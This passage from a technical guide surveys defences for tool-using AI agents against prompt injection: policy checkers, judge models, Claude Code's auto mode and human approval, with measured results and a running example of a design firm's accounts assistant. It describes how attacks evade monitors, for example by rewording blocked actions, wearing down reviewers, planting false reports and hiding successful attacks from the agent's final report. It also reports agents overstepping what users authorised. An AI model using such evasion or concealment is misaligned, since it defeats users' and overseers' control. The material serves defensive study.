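A checker can look at the right arguments and still miss an attack, for example if it examines only the first recipient of an email and an outsider is further down the list. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four checkers of increasing strictness on 13 tasks with 12 tools. Five of the tools read material such as emails and web pages, and the other seven can do damage, such as by deleting files or changing the settings of industrial equipment. A separate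 program judged each run by its effects, without using the checkers' verdicts.

The researchers first collected 33 attack variants that would succeed if nothing stopped them. Many disguised a forbidden argument as a permitted one. They then ran the tasks with two real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, in 156 attacked episodes per model for each checker. The table shows how many variants each checker would admit and the share of episodes in which the attacker achieved their goal.

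| Checker | Variants admitted, of 33 | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Only actions the task needs, plus a rule on confidential data | 1 | 1.3% (2 episodes) | 7.7% (12 episodes) |

A list of permitted tools gives little protection, because an attacker can often reach their goal with a tool the task needs. Hardening the argument checks reduced the number of attack variants they let through from 18 to 6. It made no clear difference with the real models, because the attacks in those runs did not vary their arguments to get past a checker. A builder who tested only with such attacks would see no reason to harden the checks.

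With the strictest checker in place, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64 and 84 percent of episodes. All 14 successful attacks came from one task, in which the user wanted a report on pressure readings and planted text led the agent to write a false one. The larger model wrote a false report in all 12 of that task's episodes. The checker limited the attacker to this one outcome, but how often it happened depended on the model.

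On the 7B model, combining spotlighting with a model that screens for injections worked better than the strictest checker, with no successful attacks and no loss of completed tasks. That result covers only fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues broke defences of both types with adaptive attacks. On the 1.5B model, the same combination let 10 percent of attacks through and cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 50 to 37 percent. The strictest checker raised that share to 71 percent because it also blocked unauthorised calls that the small model made on its own.

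Aljumaily and colleagues used simulations for cases they did not test on real models. One simulated a fully compromised model that obeys every injection and tries every variant. Without a checker, the attacks succeeded in every episode. With the strictest checker, they succeeded in 23 percent of episodes, and none of those successes involved the most harmful actions.

Human approval appears only in the simulations, where the reviewer at first misses 10 percent of forbidden actions and misses more as requests pile up. Requiring approval for the most dangerous actions made no difference with the strictest checker, which already blocked them. Requiring approval for any action with an effect once the agent had read untrusted content reduced the compromised model's success rate from 23.1 to 8.7 percent and added 0.57 requests per harmless task. With no checker, the compromised model kept submitting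 requests until the reviewer missed something, and it achieved a severe action in every episode. Automatically denying every request after the first in an episode cut the share of episodes with a severe action to 17.3 percent.

These percentages depend on assumptions about reviewers that nobody has measured, so they are useful mainly for showing how an attacker can wear a reviewer down. The measured results are also limited, because the researchers wrote the 13 tasks themselves, used small models, and gave the strictest checker the same list of authorised actions that the judging program used. They acknowledge that this partly explains the checker's near-perfect score. A firm has to write its own list, and in the simulation the average harm more than doubled when each rule had a one-in-five chance of being missing.

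### FORGE's policies and their costs

Palumbo and colleagues write FORGE's policies in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. FORGE stores every message, tool call and result in a graph, with links to whatever each may depend on, and the policy follows those links. In this style, the rule about account numbers would be:

```
Tainted(x) :- FromOutsider(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
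Deny(p)    :- Payment(p), AccountNumber(p, n), Tainted(n).
```

The first two lines mean that something is tainted if it came from an outsider or depends on anything tainted. The third denies a payment whose account number is tainted. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, FORGE denies it.

Because the graph preserves dependencies, a policy can also require steps in a certain order. In one demonstration, a coding agent could not publish its work until it passed a security scan that covered every recent edit, including the last one. The agent had written a database query that was open to SQL injection. The rule forced it to run the scan, which found the flaw, and then to fix the query.

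The table compares agents without and with FORGE. For the first three policies, the agent without FORGE is the one that had only a rule in its prompt and leaked the merger plans in every trial.

| Policy | Attacks or violations | Tasks completed | Mean time | Mean cost of model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance levels, agent cleared for "secret" | 5 of 5 → 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 | 5.3 → 7.6 s | Under half a cent |
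| Clearance levels, agent cleared for "top secret" | 5 of 5 → 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 | 5.3 → 7.9 s | Under half a cent |
| No outside email that depends on both untrusted and sensitive data | 5 of 5 → 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 | 5.3 → 11.1 s | Under half a cent |
| Approval before use of a drug database | 40 violations → 0 | 15 of 15 → 15 of 15 | 59.4 → 67.3 s | 5.9 → 7.1 cents |
| Airline customer-service rules | Not comparable | 74.7% → 81.5% | 67.1 → 70.7 s | 25.7 → 26.6 cents |
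| Retail customer-service rules | Not comparable | 86.3% → 87.4% | 63.8 → 63.6 s | 25.6 → 26.1 cents |
| AgentDojo, label on the whole context | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% | 5.9 → 10.2 s | Not recorded |
| AgentDojo, origin of each value | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 5.9 → 7.7 s | Not recorded |

FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond in the airline test, and most of the delay elsewhere came from agents that retried after a denial. In the customer-service tests, agents completed slightly more tasks with FORGE, because a denial with an explanation often led them to the correct action. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline trials, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those 68.

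These explanations conflict with Dongol's advice to keep denials out of the model's context. Explaining why a call failed can help an agent correct a mistake, but it can also help a deceived agent look for a call that works. For the accounts assistant, the explanations are probably worth having if the checker also limits the number of retries.

The last two rows of the table show how label explosion reduces the number of tasks agents complete. The first AgentDojo policy, taken from an earlier Microsoft system called FIDES, blocks almost every action with consequences once the agent has read something untrusted. The second, written by Palumbo and colleagues, checks each value separately. If the user asked for an email to a particular address, the agent may send it there even after reading an untrusted web page. The two policies were about equally secure, but agents completed almost twice as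 many tasks under the second.

That gain requires a more complicated policy. The user must have requested the type of action, and its specific target must come from the user or a trusted record. If the user describes the target indirectly, as in "delete the largest file", the checker works out from the file listing which file is largest and compares it with the agent's choice. Under an early version of this rule, an agent could delete the largest file, list the files again, and then delete the next one, which was now the largest. The revised rule denies the deletion if a different file fits the description in any listing the agent has seen.

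The AgentDojo results come from GPT-4o, now an old model, and one type of fixed attack. The comparison between the two policies is more reliable than the low attack success rates, since both were tested against the same attacks in the same system.

### Fewer requests for approval

An agent that completes a third of its tasks is of little use, but Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to checkers. Coding assistants and similar products commonly ask a person before any action with consequences. An undefended agent with a high benchmark score would in practice have interrupted its user many times. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, therefore count how many tasks an agent completes with a limited number of approvals:

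$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

TCR is the task completion rate, and TCR@0 is the share of tasks that an agent completes without any approval. In the test, the ordinary agent needs approval for every action with consequences, while an agent with labels needs it only for actions that break the policy. The table gives results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

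| Agent | Approvals needed over all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every action with consequences | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels on the whole context | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which can hide untrusted text from the planning model | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA, Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, tells the planning model which labels its context carries and which policy applies to each tool, but adds no new enforcement to FIDES. If opening an email would block the payment tool, the agent can use this information to make its payments first, or to have a quarantined model extract the one value it needs. Before opening hidden text, the agent must explain why it needs the text and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

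PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2 percent versus 75.7 percent).

The researchers counted approvals on tasks without attacks and assumed that users would approve legitimate actions and stop all others. Endorsement relies heavily on that assumption. If the manager endorses an email from Oriel, everything in it becomes trusted, including any instruction the manager did not read, and later payments based on it need no approval. The manager could reasonably endorse a single value, such as a due date, but should almost never endorse a whole email from outside the firm.

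### Translating the written rules

Someone has to write the code for these checkers from rules in ordinary language. A programmer can do this for three short rules in an afternoon, but a hospital or an airline may have hundreds, so researchers have tried using language models to translate the rules into code. This again relies on the model's interpretation, but the model translates the rules before any attacker's text arrives, and people can inspect the result.

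*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a pipeline that translates an agent's instructions into rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon. Software first derives the permitted vocabulary from the agent's tool definitions, so the model that drafts the rules cannot invent a tool or an argument. A program then checks the draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that could never have any effect, while a second model judges whether the rules match the original instructions. The first model revises the rules in response to both.

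Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records. Hong and colleagues, who created the rules, had hand-coded 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through their Cedar rules and found many more violations than the hand-written code covered. Even when that code had been running during the recordings, the Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs.

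Mondl and colleagues present this as broader coverage, which it may be, but the rules may also be too strict. They blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to write to a medical record, and a policy that blocked every write would have scored at least as well. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before writing anything. The researchers measured coverage but not whether the agent could still do its job, so the results can't show whether the translation was thorough or too strict.

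The Cedar policies could also fail open, because their base rule permits every action that no other rule forbids. If the translator misses a rule, the action it should have forbidden goes ahead without any error, although the surrounding software does block the agent's actions if the policy engine breaks down. Cedar also keeps no memory between calls, so other software has to determine whether the user has confirmed a change and pass the result to Cedar. A mistake about what counts as a confirmation would make even a perfectly translated rule fail.

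*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why it is hard to verify a translation of written rules into code. The text and the code should give the same verdict in every situation the agent could reach. But ordinary language is ambiguous, so the text often has no single verdict, and any automatic comparison relies on a fallible reading of it. Someone must first settle what terms such as "sensitive" refer to. The paper suggests that stricter formats for written rules might make the comparison more reliable, and that a translator should come with a limit on how far its code can depart from the text. Both are open research problems.

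Palumbo and colleagues tested how well a partial check works. Their pipeline numbers each requirement in an airline's rules and links it to the code that implements it. A model that has not seen the requirement describes the code, and the pipeline compares that description with the requirement. Finally, the pipeline revises the policy until its verdicts on recorded decisions match a judge model's, except where someone finds that the judge was wrong.

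They ran the pipeline five times and tested each policy on three new tasks, with five trials per task. All five policies had passed every check. Two completed all 15 trials, as did a hand-written policy, but the worst completed only 10. Most failures came from one error. The airline requires an accepted reason for a cancellation only when the customer relies on travel insurance, but the faulty policies required a reason every time, or a confirmation in the customer's latest message. The recorded decisions included three attempts to cancel, all of which broke the rules, so a policy that refused every cancellation agreed with the judge on all three.

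The builder of the accounts assistant can avoid this by testing the code on both permitted and forbidden actions, since wrongly blocking a payment is inconvenient and wrongly allowing one is a security failure. For example, a payment of exactly 1,000 euros should go through, and one of 1,000.01 euros should not.

### Preventing the model from writing a forbidden call

A policy can also take effect while the model is writing. Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, built CoDA for diffusion language models, which start from a noisy sequence and revise all of it over many steps, instead of writing one token after another. At each step, the model predicts a probability for every possible token at every position. CoDA finds the parts of the draft that contain a tool name or a sensitive argument and replaces the prediction $\hat{x}$ with the closest one that the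 policy permits:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{F}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y \,\|\, \hat{x})$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the set of predictions compatible with the policy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. CoDA applies the restriction to whole values because restricting each token separately would let the model combine the first half of Brandt's account number with the second half of Oriel's.

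The researchers attacked two diffusion models on AgentDojo with a search that tried up to 100 injections per scenario. When people had checked and revised the policies, no attack succeeded on either model. When a current model such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 wrote the policy once, without review, attacks succeeded in about 10 percent of the banking scenarios and none outside banking. The policy-writing model received only the user's request, the tool definitions and the available constraints, so no injection could have influenced it. The attacks most likely succeeded because some of its banking policies permitted too much.

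CoDA keeps the agent from proposing calls that a checker would deny. But unlike an external checker, which works with any model, it requires control over how the model generates text, and a firm that uses a model through an online service seldom has that control. CoDA also reduced the share of banking tasks that the agent completed.

### Permitted actions with false content

The false pressure report in Aljumaily and colleagues' test got past the strictest checker because the user had asked for a report and the agent wrote it to the right place. No rule about tools, recipients or file names could have stopped it. In the AgentDojo runs where FORGE's policies were combined with reminders of the user's request, the only successful attacks made the agent recommend the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which involved no tool call for FORGE to check.

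The firm can catch Oriel's 990-euro bill for printing that Oriel never did if it keeps its own record of orders. Staff would enter each order when they place it, and the checker would deny any payment without a matching order. This works whenever the firm has an independent record of the fact in question, but it has none for much of what the assistant reads and writes. For example, the assistant's summary of a supplier's excuse for a late delivery would pass every check whether or not the excuse was true.

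Some rules cannot be translated into code at all. Mondl and colleagues left out the medical rules that would have required software to judge the content of the agent's answers, such as one against copying out full records and others about clinical reasoning. The accounts assistant's fourth rule, to be discreet about clients, also requires judging content. The firm could make it unnecessary for most emails by allowing only fixed sentences. But if a client's delivery is late and the assistant has to explain the delay to a printer in its own words, code that compares arguments cannot determine whether the explanation is discreet, so someone or something has to read the draft before it is sent.

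## Having a second model or a person approve actions

Suppose a client of the design firm runs short of cash and postpones a brochure, and the accounts assistant gives that reason in a draft email to Oriel Print. The firm's checker can't apply rule 4, on discretion. It would block this draft and every harmless explanation too, because they all draw on a client's messages. If the firm wants the assistant to write emails with such explanations, a judge model or a person has to approve each one.

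Rules that need this kind of judgement are common. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined developers' security rules in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's file of standing instructions. Claude Code's built-in permission controls could enforce an estimated 16.6 percent of them, according to an automated classifier, and human labels suggested that the true share was lower. Some of the remaining rules concern content, such as never committing secrets to a repository, and others depend on meaning or on the state of a system. Not all of them need approval, though, because custom code can do more than a permission pattern. For example, a program that searches for passwords before each commit would enforce much of the rule about secrets.

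Written rules should take effect before the approval step, so that a mistaken approval cannot override them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies deny and ask rules before the judge model reviews anything.

### What a judge model should read

A judge model needs at least rule 4 and the exact text of the draft to assess the email to Oriel. More information would help it decide, but some of it could include an attacker's text. *ScopeJudge* (2026) compares five choices of input for judges that supervise security-testing agents, from a fixed policy and the proposed call to the agent's whole transcript. It considers how many tokens each choice uses and what fraction of the input an attacker might control. That fraction is only a rough guide to the risk, since one well-chosen sentence may be enough to mislead a judge.

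For the accounts assistant, the possible inputs are these.

| Input | What the judge learns | How an outsider could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's rules | What the firm forbids | Not at all, if only staff can edit them |
| The manager's messages | What the manager asked for | Only if software pastes outside text into them |
| The proposed call and earlier calls | The exact recipient, amount and wording | Through the agent, which may copy an outsider's words into an argument |
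| The agent's reasoning | Why the agent chose this action | Through the agent, which may repeat a false claim as its own conclusion |
| Tool results | The facts behind the action | Directly |
| Facts that code looks up | For example, which clients Oriel prints for | Only by changing the record |

The agent's reasoning is the easiest of these inputs to withhold from the judge. If Oriel's email has convinced the assistant that the manager approved an invoice by phone, the assistant will state the approval as fact in its reasoning, and the judge may believe it for the same reason the assistant did.

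Tool results are harder to withhold from the judge. If Oriel's last email mentioned the client's money troubles, the draft reveals nothing new, but a judge that never reads Oriel's emails cannot know this and may block a harmless reply. Letting the judge read them exposes it to any instructions Oriel could put in them.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) takes the second option with precautions. Its judge receives excerpts of retrieved text inside tags that name the tool they came from. The judge's prompt labels the excerpts as data and any command inside them as a sign of attack. The judge looks for passages that don't fit what each source normally contains, such as an email that gives orders to an AI. This may catch many planted instructions, but not a forged notice of a new bank account, because such a notice contains no instructions.

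Another option is to have ordinary code collect the facts. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with shell commands, whose text often reveals little about their effects. For example, `make clean && make` may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because its effect depends on a file in the project. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a container with no network access and holds back the output. It then gives a judge model a short report of which files changed, which credentials the command read and which connections it attempted. If the judge allows the command, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

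The researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. They paired each task with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool, and they varied what the judge read.

| What the judge read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
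| Full dialogue and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Giving the judge more of the conversation made it more likely to flag everything, including the safe twins. When given the observed effects, it could tell harmful cases from their safe twins, and it did slightly better without the conversation. The conversation may have been unhelpful because of the test itself, since a destroyed source file looks wrong whatever the user asked for. In other cases, whether a deletion is harmful depends on the request. The test also had no attacker who adapted to Caper, for example by writing a tool that behaves well when it detects the container, or by putting text in a file that the report passes to the judge.

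The accounts assistant can't do a trial run of an email or a payment, because neither can be taken back. But code could still check which clients the draft mentions, whether Oriel is working for them, and who else would receive the message, then pass the results to the judge. The judge would then have some of the facts in Oriel's emails without reading anything Oriel wrote.

It is less clear whether the judge should run on a different model from the agent. PlanFlip's critic shared a model with the planner, and the evidence from it was mixed.

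### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode is the best-documented judge in wide use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original March 2026 design, which handles an action as follows.

1. When a tool returns a result, a separate scan looks for attempts to hijack the agent. If it finds one, it adds a warning to the agent's context. The agent still reads the text.
2. When the agent proposes an action, the user's permission rules apply first. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no further review.
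3. For most other actions, a judge model gives a single-token answer, to block or to allow. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
4. If that answer is to block, the same model considers the same input again, this time with written reasoning, and makes the final decision.
5. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

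The two-stage judge, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' output or the agent's reasoning. It doesn't read the reasoning because an agent can produce persuasive justifications for a bad action. When Anthropic included both the output and the reasoning, the classifier did worse on a set of actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

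The classifier doesn't see query results, so if a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a result or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep injected text away from the classifier.

The protection also depends on what counts as a user's message. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) instructed auto mode's agent to propose particular calls so that they could record the verdicts. When they put this instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented, so they moved it to the system prompt. A workflow that pastes strangers' text into the user's message, as Cline's did with issue titles, could therefore lead both the agent and the judge to treat that text as the user's instructions. The same problem arises when one Claude agent delegates work to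 another, because the second agent receives the first one's instruction as a user message. Anthropic has the classifier review the task before the handover and again after the second agent finishes.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Actions tested | Number | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
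|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user authorised | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms to about one in 250, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to the action. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. A judge for the accounts assistant could make the same mistake by treating the manager's approval of Oriel's last invoice as approval of the next one. Anthropic tried to correct the classifier's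 mistake by changing the prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The 17 percent figure is the most relevant to real work but the least precise. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. Anthropic drew the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a classifier to detect too.

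Later tests gave very different results depending on which actions they used. A pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, used records of real coding sessions with attackers' actions inserted. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after changes that mostly gave it more facts, such as whether a repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. The final test included some attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Among these, the classifier caught about half of the ones it had previously missed.

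*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent could touch. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far. One reason was that 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier never reviews. None of the requests involved an injection, but the results show that harmful actions can go unchecked when they are of a type the designers exempted from review.

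Sharma and colleagues tested more broadly how many actions a defence would permit that the task did not need. They gave auto mode thousands of such calls on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, whether or not an agent would have proposed them. It allowed 30 percent of them, weighted by potential harm. Simply allowing all calls to the tools each task needed would have permitted 36 percent, while four research defences, including CaMeL and Progent, permitted 8 to 13 percent in their standard configurations. For 74 of 581 planted attacks, auto mode would have allowed every call the attacker needed.

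However, auto mode interfered less with legitimate work. It refused at most 2.5 percent of the optional calls that a task could reasonably include, while each of the others refused at least 5 percent. Auto mode reduced task completion by 3.4 percentage points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to auto mode, because Anthropic built it for coding and AgentDojo has no coding tasks. But a firm that wants a similar judge for payments can expect it to let many attacks through unless written rules check the amounts and recipients first.

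Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode, but with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna as the classifier, so their results are better evidence about the classifier's inputs than about Anthropic's model. Of the tasks with hidden harm, 62.7 percent ended badly with auto mode, compared with 71.6 percent when nothing reviewed the commands. When they replaced the classifier with Caper and kept the same agent and judge model, the figure fell to 6.9 percent.

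In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (August 2026), which Willison (2026) discusses, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported getting injected code to run despite auto mode. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had published a commissioned evaluation in which all 720 attack attempts failed. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that auto mode relies on a best-effort classifier and offers no security guarantee. Anthropic considers the real boundary to be operating-system isolation and control over network connections.

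### When the judge blocks or gives no answer

A judge model can fail without being deceived, by returning an unreadable reply or none at all. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, Claude Code denies the action in either case, whereas the guards in Shang and colleagues' tests let the call run when they failed.

The limit on repeated blocks matters because a hijacked agent can keep rewording a forbidden action. If a judge wrongly allows each version with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ versions gets through is

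$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is 5 percent, the chance that at least one version gets past the judge is 14 percent for three versions and 92 percent for fifty. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice, a judge that detects one version will probably detect similar ones, but every extra attempt still helps the attacker.

In March, an unattended Claude Code run ended when it reached the limit on blocked actions, because there was nobody to ask. Now the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This is more convenient when the blocks are false alarms, but it gives a hijacked agent more chances to get a harmful action approved. The builder of the accounts assistant should end the run at the limit, since stopping a payment run early does the firm little harm.

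### People and auto mode on the same dangerous commands

Anthropic justified making auto mode the default in August 2026 partly by comparing it with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers approved or refused the agent's commands in a test environment. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the vendor recorded the answer.

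The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 percent). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how often each caught a command that the other allowed, so readers can calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by only one, or by neither.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

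Requiring approval from both auto mode and a person for every command would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. People also became less careful over a session. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change.

This is good evidence that people who approve a long series of routine prompts will miss an obvious danger, but weaker evidence about people protecting something of their own. The testers had no codebase to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. They knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, but they may have thought the goal was to finish the coding task.

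Anthropic also gives no rate of wrongly blocked commands from these sessions for either kind of reviewer, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Nobody designed the commands to deceive the classifier. An attacker who knows that a model reviews each action will try to write one that the model will classify as routine, and a person might or might not recognise it as harmful. Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study, so another group would need to repeat it with different commands before a builder could rely on the size of the gap.

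In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous. Still, they suggest that users read plans more closely than repeated requests to approve shell commands.

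A model regraded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own modes and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

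### Designing approvals for the accounts assistant

The manager's approval requests should look as little as possible like the prompts in that study. First, code must write the question, not the assistant. If the assistant writes it, an email that has deceived the assistant can also influence what the manager reads, and the manager might see only "Approve Oriel's usual invoice?" Code can take the details from the tool call and show them in full, such as "1,850 euros to Oriel Print, to the account on the supplier list." For the email about the late brochure, the manager should see the complete text and every recipient.

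An action's exact arguments may still not reveal what it will do. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a user asked for a database migration and the agent proposed the migration command, which also deleted three tables. The problem was visible in the command's effects, because the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The payment screen could similarly show facts from the firm's own records, such as the total paid to Oriel this month and whether there is a matching order.

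Dongol's examples of approved replies show why an approval should cover only the tool call shown on the screen. Claude Code applies a similar standard to approvals that a user types into the conversation. The message has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch the agent will overwrite, and the approval normally covers one action.

The number of approval requests also needs a limit, because too many make people careless and can lead them to remove the check. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. The design firm can keep the number low by letting code handle small payments and using fixed sentences for routine emails. The manager might then have only a few large invoices and one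 or two unusual emails a week, few enough to read properly. Code should stop the run if the assistant sends many more requests than normal, since in Aljumaily and colleagues' simulations a persistent attacker could wear a reviewer down.

The assistant writes so few emails that the firm doesn't need a judge model to decide which ones the manager reads. It might need one if the assistant wrote dozens a day. The judge would then pass only doubtful drafts to the manager, and any indiscreet draft it misjudged would be sent without the manager reading it. For now, a judge could mark the sentence in each draft that seems most likely to reveal something about a client, and the manager would still decide whether to approve the draft.

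The builder also has to decide what happens when the manager doesn't answer. Claude Code's dontAsk mode, meant for unattended work, denies any call that would otherwise prompt the user for approval. The accounts assistant should do the same, putting Oriel's payment on hold and listing it in the closing report. It must never treat silence as consent, and it should not be able to repeat the question until someone says yes. If the manager approves the payment three days later, the checker should apply its rules again before any money moves, because staff may have removed Oriel from the supplier list by then. The firm should also name a second person who can answer during holidays. Otherwise late invoices will pile up, and someone may switch the approvals off.

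## Testing whether plans and constraints hold

The accounts assistant now has a checker for its first three rules, and the manager approves large payments and any email the assistant writes in its own words. In theory, no supplier's email can get money to Kestrel. But the checker's code may have bugs, and the builder may have missed a way around it, so the firm should attack a copy of the assistant before connecting the real one to its bank.

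### Deciding what counts as a failure

The builder starts with a list of forbidden effects that a program can recognise. Money must not reach an account that isn't on the supplier list, no supplier may get more than 1,000 euros in a week without a recorded approval, and client data must not reach an outside address. With a vaguer goal, such as "the assistant resists manipulation", someone would have to decide after each run whether the assistant had failed.

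The copy runs with a simulated bank and mail server. After each run, a separate program searches the bank's ledger and the server's outbox for forbidden effects. It does not use the assistant's account of the run or the verdicts of the checker or any judge model, because the test is meant to find their mistakes. PlanFlip's success rates are hard to interpret because a critic running on the attacked model produced them.

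Client data is harder to recognise than a wrong account number. Testers often solve this with a *canary*, an invented secret used only to detect leaks. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, a test for coding agents, plants canaries in a file and in the system's settings, and runs the agent in a container with no network connection so no data can actually get out. The design firm could invent a client with a unique phone number and search every outgoing email for it. This search would miss a number spelled out in words, so someone should also read a sample of the emails.

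### Attacks that the final reply leaves out

An agent's closing report may not mention that an attack succeeded. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, measures how often this happens by splitting the attack success rate (ASR) in two:

$$\text{ASR} = \text{CSR} + \text{OSR}$$

The *covert success rate* (CSR) is the share of attacks that succeed without leaving a trace in the agent's final reply. The *overt success rate* (OSR) is the share that succeed but that the user can detect from the reply.

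In the logs, successful attacks were usually overt when the run ended with the attacker's task and covert when the agent returned to the user's task before finishing, because ReAct agents tend to summarise whatever they did last.

The researchers then built ICoA, which adds one sentence to an existing attack to steer the final reply towards the user's request. It raised the covert success rate on all three models tested. The highest rate was 33.7 percent, on Qwen3-235B, 3.3 percentage points above the best existing attack. That attack was not designed to be covert, but it already escaped the user's notice about 30 percent of the time. ICoA kept its advantage when defensive prompts lowered the overall success rate.

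If the accounts assistant paid Kestrel first and then Brandt and Oriel, its report to the manager might omit the payment to Kestrel. The builder should count such cases separately, since a manager who knows about a wrong payment may still be able to stop it. An attack is still a failure if the report includes the wrong payment, because the money may be gone before the manager reads it. A simple way to prevent omissions is to have code list the payments from the bank's records.

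### Runs without an attack

Each attacked run needs a matching run with the same emails minus the planted text. Wang's measurements showed that agents vary their plans even without an attack, so a changed plan is evidence of an attack's effect only if the change is larger than usual. The builder could measure the usual variation by running the assistant 20 times on one week's inbox and recording which steps it takes and in what order. Further runs with harmless extra text, such as a supplier's holiday opening hours, would show how much any added text changes the plan.

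The builder also uses the unattacked runs to measure how much the safeguards interfere with normal work, recording how many invoices the assistant handles correctly, how many legitimate payments the assistant refuses or the checker blocks, and how often the assistant asks the manager. The inbox should include awkward but legitimate cases, such as an invoice from a supplier that really has changed banks, where staff have already updated its entry.

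### Breaking the safeguards on purpose

An attack test shows how the system handles an attack when every part works as the builder intended, while a fault test breaks one part and checks whether the system still blocks the forbidden action.

| Fault | Safe result | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The checker crashes | No payment or email goes out | The tools can run without the checker |
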